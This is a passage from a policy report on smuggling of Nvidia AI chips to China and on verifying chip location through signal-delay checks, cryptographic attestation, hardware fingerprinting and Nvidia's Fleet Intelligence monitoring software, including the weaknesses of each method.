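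DePue's group also estimated that the five largest training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips in all, including 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The group has little confidence in these numbers, which rest on guesses about how long training took and how efficiently it used the chips. Even if all of them had been smuggled, they would make up less than 3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000.

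### The chips on China Telecom's network

DePue's method identifies the hardware but not its location. A scan by Lava, an Israeli security firm, offers some evidence of both. Data centers monitor their GPUs with an Nvidia program called DCGM Exporter, which some operators leave open to the internet without a password. Anyone who connects can read each GPU's exact model and unique identifier. In October 2026 Lava reported finding 4,724 Nvidia GPUs this way at internet addresses in China. They included 374 from the Blackwell generation, of which 32 were B300s.

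The Information linked the addresses of the B300s to the state-owned carrier China Telecom. Lava cautioned that an address does not prove where a chip is, because a private network or proxy can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere. A Chinese company renting four eight-chip servers in Malaysia could produce the same result. Lava also said its finding did not establish an export violation.

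If the B300s really are in China, though, someone probably broke US law to get them there. The scan can't show how many others there are, because it finds only systems that operators have left exposed, and careful buyers of smuggled chips would presumably protect theirs with a password.

### Nvidia's half of one percent

Huang conceded to the Senate that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia's chips in them, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The dispute is now mainly about scale. When Lava published its scan, Nvidia responded that diversion was "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

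Nvidia did not say what total the percentage is based on. The only total in its statement is the "tens of millions of GPUs" in service in approved countries. Half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000, and of 30 million it is 150,000, which is close to the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. Nvidia's figure could therefore be accurate even if smuggling is on the scale its critics allege. If the total also includes GPUs too weak to need a license, counting them lowers the percentage without accounting for any more controlled chips.

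The other half of the fraction is also too small, because court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found and prosecutors pursued. They leave out Megaspeed, where nobody has brought charges. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher in Tavenner's interview, compares the known cases to the visible part of an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent is hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount if 50 percent is hidden, and ten times if 90 percent is.

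Because the policy is meant to limit China's computing power, smuggling should be measured against that computing power, not against Nvidia's worldwide sales. In its statement, Nvidia called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has, but gave no numbers. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they provided roughly a third of all China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia's description fits the bottom of CNAS's range, but the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list alone add up to about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or made itself.

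Nvidia's failure to find diversion would be stronger evidence against it if the company had looked harder. Only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a *New York Times* investigation carried by *The Business Times*. The investigation also found shipping records showing that Megaspeed received more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips in the eight months after July 2025, when it was already on Nvidia's list of companies not to sell to.

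## How signal delay shows where a chip is

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely partly because nobody can check a chip's location remotely. A useful check has to work even when the chip's owner wants it to fail. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares this method with the alternatives and judges it the hardest to fake but the least precise.

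### Why satellites and internet addresses work poorly

Satellite signals can locate a phone to within about 3 meters in good conditions, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that they often cannot get through the walls of the data centers that house AI chips. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a small transmitter can imitate them. Brass and Aarne cite one demonstration of this that cost about $200. In another, researchers from the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

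Europe's Galileo satellites send signals that a receiver can authenticate. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signals at data centers near a restricted country's border. It builds on Brass and Aarne's work and draws on interviews with seven academics. The owner would have to install an antenna, and authentication may not stop someone from recording a genuine signal in one place and replaying it in another.

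Every computer on the internet has an address, and databases match those addresses to places. But an owner can route traffic through a computer in another country and show that computer's address instead, which is why Lava could not be sure that the B300s it found on China Telecom's network were in China. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired draft that engineers filed with the Internet Engineering Task Force, says address-based checks are easy to fake.

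In ping-based location verification, a trusted server measures the signal delay, and the chip's owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Satellite positioning and IP addresses, by contrast, rely on evidence from equipment that the owner controls.

### One timed exchange

Following the design note, with a signed challenge as the timed message, a check by landmark servers would go roughly like this:

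1. **Connection.** The server that holds the AI chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark. Most AI chips cannot manage this themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes their messages along.
2. **Challenge.** The landmark generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts timing.
3. **Reply.** The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
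4. **Check.** The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature is valid.
5. **Repetition.** The landmark does this about 20 times and keeps the shortest time.
6. **Other landmarks.** Several more landmarks near the chip's claimed location repeat the process.

The landmark has to send a new number each time. Otherwise the owner could collect signed replies in advance, store them on a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. The landmark times the reply with its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's. The signature ties the reply to one chip, provided nobody has extracted the key.

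### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about two-thirds as fast in the glass of a fiber-optic cable. That is 200 km per millisecond. A signal that goes to the chip and back covers the distance twice, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds up to 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the landmark. If a reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It is probably much closer, because some of that time goes to detours in the cable, waiting in network equipment and the chip signing its reply. These delays can only lengthen the measured time, so they can make the circle around the landmark too large but never too small.

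Data can take long detours. Brass and Aarne traced the likely path of data from Moscow to a website hosted in New York. The cities are about 7,500 km apart, but the path was 11,050 km long and passed through Stockholm twice. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, a 356-millisecond delay shows only that the two ends are within 35,600 km of each other. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 milliseconds does not rule out any location.

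Radio and laser links through air or space can carry a signal faster than fiber. To allow for them, a verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km per millisecond. No owner could beat that limit, but more chips with honest owners would fail the test because their circles would be 50% wider. After trying real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

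### Combining several landmarks

One landmark can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each gets a reply from the chip in 6 milliseconds. The chip must lie within 600 km of both, which leaves a lens-shaped area between them, 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third landmark beyond one end of the lens could rule out much of its length.

If two circles do not overlap, at least one measurement must be wrong, since the chip cannot be in two places. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026), the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, which sells location technology, propose that landmarks also time one another regularly, so that a server reporting false times would stand out.

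Landmarks can also use these measurements to estimate how long signals normally take in each region. The design note proposes that they plot delay against known distance and use a curve that covers about 95 percent of the observations. This would make the circles smaller. The note cites tests that came within about 100 km of the true location using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. But the calibrated circles are only estimates, and an owner with an unusually fast connection could make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is.

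### Malaysia is easy and the Vietnamese border is hard

To enforce export controls, a verifier only needs to know that a chip is outside restricted countries, not its exact location. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km if the signal travels through fiber, or within 450 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of China, apart from small islands, is Hainan province, about 1,950 km away. A chip there would need at least 19.5 milliseconds to reply through fiber, so a 3-millisecond reply rules out that location.

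Data centers in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, could meet a 3-millisecond limit. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, would miss it because the fastest possible reply through fiber takes 3.1 milliseconds. The verifier could safely raise the limit to 12 milliseconds, which corresponds to a maximum distance of 1,800 km even at the higher speed. That limit is almost four times the minimum travel time for Kuala Lumpur, which leaves room for detours and congestion.

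Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in northern Vietnam. The city of Lang Son is about 15 km from the Chinese border and roughly 130 km from Hanoi, and the border is about 135 km from Hanoi. A landmark in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within 1.35 milliseconds to rule out China, and the signal's round trip to Lang Son alone takes 1.3 milliseconds. That leaves 0.05 milliseconds for every detour, switch and signature. A landmark in Lang Son would have to receive the reply within 0.15 milliseconds.

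The table compares these cases using approximate straight-line distances. The last two columns give the longest round-trip time that would still rule out China, first at the speed of light in fiber and then in a vacuum.

| Chip and landmark | Distance between them | Landmark to China | Fastest possible fiber reply | Limit, fiber speed | Limit, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, from Singapore | 310 km | 1,950 km | 3.1 ms | 19.5 ms | 13 ms |
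| Tokyo, from Osaka | 400 km | 960 km | 4 ms | 9.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Hanoi, from a landmark in Hanoi | 10 km | 135 km | 0.1 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Lang Son, from Hanoi | 130 km | 135 km | 1.3 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Lang Son, from a landmark in Lang Son | 2 km | 15 km | 0.02 ms | 0.15 ms | 0.1 ms |

Whether a chip passes the check can depend on the signal speed assumed. Brass and Aarne work through the Osaka case with real network data. A chip in Tokyo would answer in about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka. They conclude that the chip is not in China, but the nearest Chinese soil, in the far northeast, is only about 30 km outside that circle. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius grows to 1,400 km and includes part of northeastern China. A landmark in Tokyo would remove this doubt. If someone resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take about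 48 milliseconds and the radius would be 4,848 km, so the chip would fail the check at either speed.

Seoul has a similar problem with two restricted neighbors. According to the blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, the city is about 390 km from China but only 38 km from North Korea. At the vacuum speed, a landmark in Seoul could rule out China if a chip replied within 2.6 milliseconds, but ruling out North Korea would require a reply within 0.25 milliseconds. The post also found that a round trip between two of Microsoft's data center regions in South Korea typically took 10 milliseconds. That delay allows for a distance of 1,000 km, so it could not rule out a location well inside China, even for a chip that never left South Korea.

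### Measurements on real machines

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the timing on servers with rented GPUs. Its landmarks came from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with registered positions.

In their best test, 169 of these devices timed a server with a B200. One reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered position, so the researchers discarded its measurement. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. The nearest device got its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself put the server within 79 km of that device.

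A server with an older V100 chip was farther from the nearest reliable landmark, and the signal delay showed only that it was within 298 km of that landmark. Using 167 devices, the researchers placed the server within 270 km of its declared site and again ruled out all 11 false locations.

A weaker setup located a machine much less precisely. A rented machine in Sofia exchanged pings with 48 public landmarks, 30 of which gave usable times. The smallest circle that had to contain the machine had a radius of 3,168 km, so the timing could rule out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. Networks often give ordinary pings low priority, which adds delay. Identifying Sofia required other evidence, including which company ran the network connection.

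The B200 result is consistent with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), but the V100 result is not. Accuracy depends heavily on how close the nearest landmark is. An error of 270 km would still be small enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from China, but even 44 km would be too large to rule out China for a chip in Lang Son, a Vietnamese city near the Chinese border.

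These tests show that the network timing works, but they don't yet show that the full check does. Alpay and Alpay timed the server that held the GPU, not a signed reply from the chip, and signing would have added some delay. Nobody was trying to deceive them. Most of the false locations they list for the Sofia test, such as Sydney and Buenos Aires, are on other continents, whereas smugglers would exploit places just across a border.

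A prototype on Nvidia's H100 came closer to actual verification of a chip's location because it used the chip's ability to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as rudimentary but successful. Transformer reports that the prototype's landmarks were servers rented from Google's cloud service, so a verifier might not have to build its own. Neither account reports how accurately the prototype located the chip.

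### How many landmarks a worldwide check needs

Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only a few, since most sites there are far from China and Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia are closer, so each major city or small region there would need its own landmark.

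Other estimates are higher. Transformer gives an estimate from the same institute of 100 to 500 servers near major data centers, and AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could locate chips accurately around the world. The estimates are for different tasks. A few landmarks can show that a chip in Brazil is not in China, but telling São Paulo from Rio de Janeiro would take many more. The Chip Security Act as revised in June 2026 mainly targets diversion to restricted countries, so the smaller network may be adequate.

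The location of the landmarks matters as well as their number. The design note recommends placing them more densely near the borders of restricted countries, and in data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers. A landmark a few kilometers from a chip helps little if the data between them goes through another country, as domestic traffic sometimes does where networks are less developed. Landmarks inside China could locate chips there more precisely, but the Chinese authorities could get physical access to them. Landmarks there are also unnecessary if the only aim is to confirm that chips are outside the country.

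### A slow reply proves nothing

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, because a distant chip could not have answered in time. A nearby chip can also reply slowly if the network is congested, the data takes a long route, or the owner adds delay on purpose. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 50 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, the delay shows only that the chip is within 5,000 km of Singapore, an area that also includes Shanghai.

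A missing reply is just as inconclusive, since an honest owner may have switched the chip off. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips also cannot respond while being shipped or stored, so the check could not detect diversion until someone installed them.

The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, but timing alone cannot show that a chip is in China. Under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, a failed confirmation could trigger a report, so that version suits timing evidence better than the 2025 version did.

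Repeating the check helps separate delays caused by congestion from suspicious ones. If congestion made half of all attempts from an honest operator's data center too slow, and each attempt were independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a million. In practice, congestion can last for hours, so attempts made within a minute of each other are likely to fail together. The design note therefore recommends comparing results over hours or days before anyone accuses the owner. A chip that is always too far away will never pass, but a chip that is where its owner says it is will also never pass if its internet provider always uses a roundabout route. The owner of that chip would need a closer landmark, a better connection or an inspection.

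Deliberate delay can also look suspicious because, as AI Frontiers points out, an owner who slows every reply may produce a range of possible locations that spans the globe. But an owner near a border could hide a move across it much more easily. Brass and Aarne describe a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, and moved to the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. One extra millisecond of round-trip time is enough to make the two places hard to tell apart.

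### Weaknesses that remain

Sources disagree about whether an owner can make a chip look closer than it is. The American Security Fund and GeoComply call this physically impossible, while Brass and Aarne warn that a fast private line could do it. The answer depends on how the verifier converts delay into distance. No connection can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but a private line that avoids the usual detours could make a chip look closer if the verifier uses a curve calibrated on ordinary internet traffic. The speed-of-light limit is therefore more secure, though the curve gives more precise estimates. A verifier could use the limit to decide whether a chip passes and the curve to choose which failures to investigate first.

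An attacker who controlled a landmark could report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Requiring several independent landmarks to agree would make such an attack harder. So would comparing the results with a central registry of where each chip is supposed to be, which Brass and Aarne propose.

Every millisecond the chip spends computing also adds 100 km to the circle's radius. Signing probably takes less than a millisecond, according to the blog post on Seoul, but even that is too long for a site like Lang Son. The verifier could subtract a fixed allowance for signing, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then move the chip farther away without being detected.

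This problem is far worse if the chip has to do more than sign. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by running a short test program on it, which takes about 2.9 seconds. They warn that variation in the running time could hide the delay caused by moving the chip. A variation of just 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, could conceal a move of 2,900 km.

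Timing locates only the device that answers. If another device in Malaysia could produce the chip's signature, the landmarks would correctly locate that device while the chip itself ran in China.

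## How a chip proves its identity, and what Nvidia's tracking software reports

A location check is useful only if the reply comes from the chip that the exporter sold. Nvidia's recent AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, a process called attestation, and the company already runs a service that checks the proof. Attestation should defeat simple fraud, such as a dummy server with copied serial-number stickers, but it is less certain to stop an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

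### How attestation works

Attestation uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The secret key signs messages, and the public key lets anyone check those signatures but not create new ones. With Nvidia's chips and the service that Nvidia describes, the process goes roughly like this:

1. **Key.** Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip. In normal use, the key never leaves the chip.
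2. **Certificate.** A digital certificate, which traces back to Nvidia, vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
3. **Challenge.** Whoever wants to check the chip sends it a new random number.
4. **Report.** The chip measures its firmware and settings, adds the random number, and signs the result with its secret key. Each measurement is a short code that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
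5. **Check.** The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service confirms that the signature is valid, that the random number is the right one, and that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate. It also compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware.
6. **Result.** The service issues a signed token that records whether the chip passed.

Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service explains that other programs can rely on these tokens, so a data center doesn't need its own checking equipment.

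Passing the attestation check shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not where the chip is or who bought it. To trace a chip in Johor to a reseller that received it in March, an investigator also needs a record of which chip went to which buyer. BIS has no such record, so it would have to get one from Nvidia or the server builders.

### Which chips can do it

Attestation lets a customer confirm that a chip is genuine before sending it anything secret. Nvidia first offered it on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to the abstract of a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Attestation was part of confidential computing, a set of features that encrypt a customer's data so that the cloud company running the server cannot read it.

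Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use, supports attestation only on the two newest generations of chips. TechRound attributes this limit to Blackwell's newer security features and reports that Nvidia was considering options for older chips. Fleet Intelligence can still monitor those older chips, and Nvidia's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, show that the company later added monitoring for Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and Ada Lovelace, released the same year as Hopper.

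| Generation | Examples | Monitoring in Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | A100, L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No, though Hopper can attest through confidential computing |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Yes |

Even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is controlled. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. Fleet Intelligence therefore cannot authenticate many of the controlled chips already abroad, including the H100s and H200s that the Hao Global smugglers allegedly shipped. This limitation matters less for the Chip Security Act, because if the Act's checks begin at the end of 2027, most newly exported Nvidia chips will probably be Blackwell or later.

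### If a key leaves its chip

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from a dishonest cloud company or a hacker who has taken over its servers, but export enforcement has to deal with an owner who can keep the chip for years and take it apart. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks. Published research shows that attackers with physical access can extract secrets from some chips.

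A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could put it on a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would pass every check while the chip worked in China. This would be worse for investigators than if the chip stopped replying, because they would have no reason to suspect anything.

One stolen key does limited harm because it lets a smuggler impersonate only one chip. A smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys and might ruin some of the chips doing so. Stealing one of Nvidia's own signing keys would do far more harm, because the thief could create certificates for devices that Nvidia never made.

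Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* shows that attestation results include the certificate's status and any reason for revocation. But someone has to discover the leak first. The surest way is probably to visit the site, where an inspector would find a small computer instead of a server full of GPUs. With attestation, inspectors could visit a few sites at random instead of counting every chip.

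If the key stays in the chip, cheating is much harder. A decoy in Malaysia would have to forward each challenge to the chip in China and wait for the signature, and the delay would exceed the timing limit.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. An owner cannot copy these differences out of the chip as a string of digits. A program running on the chip can measure some of them, and the result is called a hardware fingerprint.

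One fingerprinting program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the race. The order varies from chip to chip. After many rounds, the program joins the recorded numbers into one long list, which serves as the chip's fingerprint.

To compare two fingerprints, the checker adds up the differences between them:

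distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + …

If one list begins 5, 9, 2 and the other begins 6, 9, 4, the first three places contribute 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Two runs on the same chip should be close together, and runs on different chips should be far apart.

Someone has to run the program on each chip before it is sold and store the resulting fingerprint. After the sale, a landmark server has the chip run the program again and compares the new fingerprint with the stored one.

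As with a signed challenge, the landmark has to send a new number each time, or the owner could replay an old answer. This number, called a seed, changes the units' random delays and which part of each unit is used. The result depends on both the chip and the seed. The owner must not be able to guess the seeds or try all of them in advance.

Registration is slow because the checker needs stored results for every seed it plans to use. In Tee and Happel's test, a run took 2.9 seconds and they used eight runs to register each seed, or about 23 seconds per seed. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds, which would take about 100 minutes to register on each chip before sale. Registering enough seeds for daily checks would take almost 12 hours. Chips already abroad would need an inspector or other trusted party to register them on site.

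### The test on 24 chips

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. They then found the stored fingerprint closest to each new one, and repeated the analysis with the runs divided in different ways.

| Method | Right chip identified | 95 percent confidence interval |
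|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Best match from two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4 percent of the time. A second run helped because a chip occasionally produced an unusual fingerprint. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the method requires.

The results are promising, but they come from only 24 chips. If the accuracy of paired checks is at the bottom of its confidence interval, a round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce about 1,500 mistakes. A chip is also more likely to closely resemble another chip in a group of 100,000 than in a group of 24. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of chips would require more runs per chip.

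The test picked the closest match from a list that always included the right chip. An export official would instead know which chip was supposed to be replying and would have to decide whether the match was close enough to accept. That requires a fixed cutoff, and a stricter cutoff would reject more impostors but also more honest owners. The experiment does not show how often an official would accept an impostor or reject an honest owner.

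Other conditions that might change a chip's fingerprint remain untested, including aging, transport, turning the power off and on, and higher temperatures in the data center. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints at several temperatures or correcting for predictable changes. The greatest security risk is that an owner might learn to simulate the chip or predict its answers well enough to pass. Tee and Happel propose keeping several different test programs in reserve, so that an owner who beat one could not be sure of beating the next.

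Nvidia is in the best position to find out how hard simulation would be. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error because the chips' inner workings are secret, and they say proprietary knowledge would greatly help in testing the program's security.

If the fingerprint has to replace the key completely, small variations in such a long run can also hide the delay from moving the chip. To tell Kuala Lumpur from Hainan, a landmark in Singapore would have to detect a difference of 16.4 milliseconds, so the running time would have to be predictable to within about 0.6 percent. An owner might save that much time by running the chip slightly faster than normal.

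A slow fingerprint might still be useful alongside a key. A smuggler who had copied the key could no longer leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer checks by itself. The chip in China would have to be available for every fingerprint check, and investigators might detect the regular traffic between the two places.

### How stable a fingerprint is

Alpay and Alpay provide some evidence about stability from a different kind of fingerprint, based on how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach parts of its memory. They recorded 358 fingerprints from a single RTX 5090, a gaming card, over six hours at full load. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average delay, and every fingerprint correlated with the first at more than 0.999.

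Heavy use therefore does not necessarily make a fingerprint less distinct. But six hours is a very short part of a chip's life, and a run with a median temperature of 62°C provides little evidence of how the fingerprint would behave in a much hotter or cooler room.

Alpay and Alpay also report that their method told two chips apart with 100 percent accuracy. The two were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 processing units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so this was much easier than telling one H200 from another. For chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research. Tee and Happel's experiment, although small, is more relevant to smuggling because a smuggler would naturally use another chip of the same model as a decoy.

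### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software identifies chips by keys rather than fingerprints. The company offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data center GPUs, mainly to help them find overheated, faulty or idle chips. A customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. The agent reads information about the machine and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see it on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Usage* guide says the agent should use less than 1 percent of the server's processor time.

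The agent can read information but cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this. The service records each server's GPU serial numbers, internet address, city, country, latitude and longitude. An inspector could visit the data center and compare these records with the machines there.

| Information | Source | Default frequency |
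|---|---|---|
| GPU's identity and firmware check | Signed by the chip itself, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Every 24 hours |
| Inventory of hardware and software | Agent on the server | Every hour |
| Temperature, power use, workload and errors | Agent on the server | Every minute |
| Label for the site, called a "compute zone" | Customer | When the customer sets or changes it |

The entry has no field for the company renting the chip, though workload data might help an auditor who already has the rental records.

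### How the software estimates location

Nvidia's guide to these entries does not explain where the coordinates come from. The version the company demonstrated privately in 2025 used confidential computing, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a combination of GPU data and measurements of network delay.

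Whether a dishonest customer could fake the location estimate depends on which message Nvidia times. If it times the chip's signed reply, the result limits how far away the chip can be. If it times an ordinary message from the server, the result locates only the server that replied, and the chip's signature adds no evidence of location. Nvidia has not said publicly which it does. An independent test of this would do more to settle the feasibility debate than another count of how many GPUs the software covers.

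The site label, such as "Johor", is even weaker evidence because the customer types it in during installation. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the label has come from the agent on the customer's server since version 1.4.2.

### Who sees the data, and what a customer can switch off

Customers see their own data on the dashboard. Nvidia runs the cloud service that stores it, although Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an early version of the manual, says the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. An investigator who arrived 14 months after a diversion might therefore find the relevant records gone.

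The arrangement Nvidia has announced gives BIS no direct access. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that the software lets customers verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits". Customers can download an inventory that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia's *Reports* guide explains that the signature proves the file came from Fleet Intelligence and that nobody has changed it since.

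The signature cannot prove that the inventory is complete. A customer can limit a report to certain sites, groups of machines or dates, and machines that never had the agent would not appear in any report. If a company bought 4,000 GPUs and showed BIS a signed list of 3,500, the list could be genuine, and the auditor would need the sales records to notice the missing 500.

Customers can also switch off most of the reporting. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide lists separate settings for attestation, the inventory, machine information, measurements and events, all on by default. A customer can turn any of them off by editing a file and restarting the agent. A separate command removes the machine's enrollment, after which the machine sends nothing more to Nvidia. The agent can save its measurements to a file on servers with no outside connection, but no landmark could time a reply from such a server.

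These options are normal in a maintenance tool but would be serious gaps if the tool were used for enforcement. Nvidia could close some of them by contract, for instance by requiring customers to leave attestation on and to explain why any machine stops reporting. The service already tracks which machines are offline. Customers can choose to have it remove those machines automatically, but it records the removals and still includes the machines in inventory reports.

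### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. It was still voluntary when it became generally available in May 2026, and its early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enroll too.

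On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to neocloud providers outside the United States, although CBS News says it applies only to "some" of them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that doesn't comply, but that would do little to deter a shell company that planned to buy once and disappear.

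Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which, like the software, requires cooperation. Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's GPU deployments and "counted every one", but he later told the Senate that some of the inspections had been blocked, The Korea Times reports.

### What 100,000 chips show about feasibility

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which is strong evidence that monitoring software can run on many AI chips without interfering with their work. It also weakens the claim that reporting on exported chips would require new hardware, at least for Blackwell and later generations, which can already attest daily.

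The software still covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia says tens of millions are in service in approved countries. If 20 million are in service, the software covers about half of one percent of them. Nearly all of the customers using it must have joined when the service was voluntary, so their experience is weak evidence of how the software would perform against an owner determined to deceive it.

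The release notes also describe innocent faults that a mandate would have to allow for. In one version, Nvidia fixed an error that gave some GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers, which an investigator could have mistaken for a sign of cloning. In another, it fixed a fault that stopped a server from sending its initial inventory if just one of its GPUs was not visible to the software, so an investigator could have thought the server was missing. The attestation result can also be "pending", "unsupported" or "unknown", as well as verified or unverified, so investigators would need to find out why a chip did not pass before accusing anyone.

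Nvidia could answer some of the remaining questions by publishing data it already has on how often chips at known sites fail attestation and how far its location estimates are from the chips' actual locations. To learn about cheating, it would have to let outside experts try to fool the system.

### AMD, Intel and independent checking

The Chip Security Act would apply to any company's controlled chips, including AMD's MI325X. But Tee and Happel, Alpay and Alpay, and the developers of the H100 location prototype tested only Nvidia hardware. The evidence for feasibility is therefore weaker for AMD, which would have to meet the same deadline.

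Intel offers an attestation service that can check whole servers, including Nvidia GPUs. It checks the processor and the GPU together, which Intel considers more secure than checking the GPU alone. But when a customer asks it to check only an Nvidia GPU, Intel's service relies on Nvidia's service to evaluate the chip. It forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and copies the answer into its own signed token.

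A regulator that used such a service would be relying on Nvidia, a company it regulates, to say whether Nvidia's chips are genuine. That is tolerable for identity, since Nvidia has little to gain from vouching for fake chips. Location is more sensitive, because Nvidia could lose a customer by reporting truthfully where a chip is. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by having independent landmark servers time the chips' signed replies. Nvidia would then supply only the certificates and reference values needed to check those replies.

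## What location checks cost and how much diversion they would catch

A ping-based check can usually show that a chip is outside China if the chip stays connected and its key stays secret. Such checks are worth having only if they expose enough smuggling to justify their cost and older methods, such as sending an inspector, could not expose as much for less money. *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's CSET, compares the options, and a companion article compares their costs.

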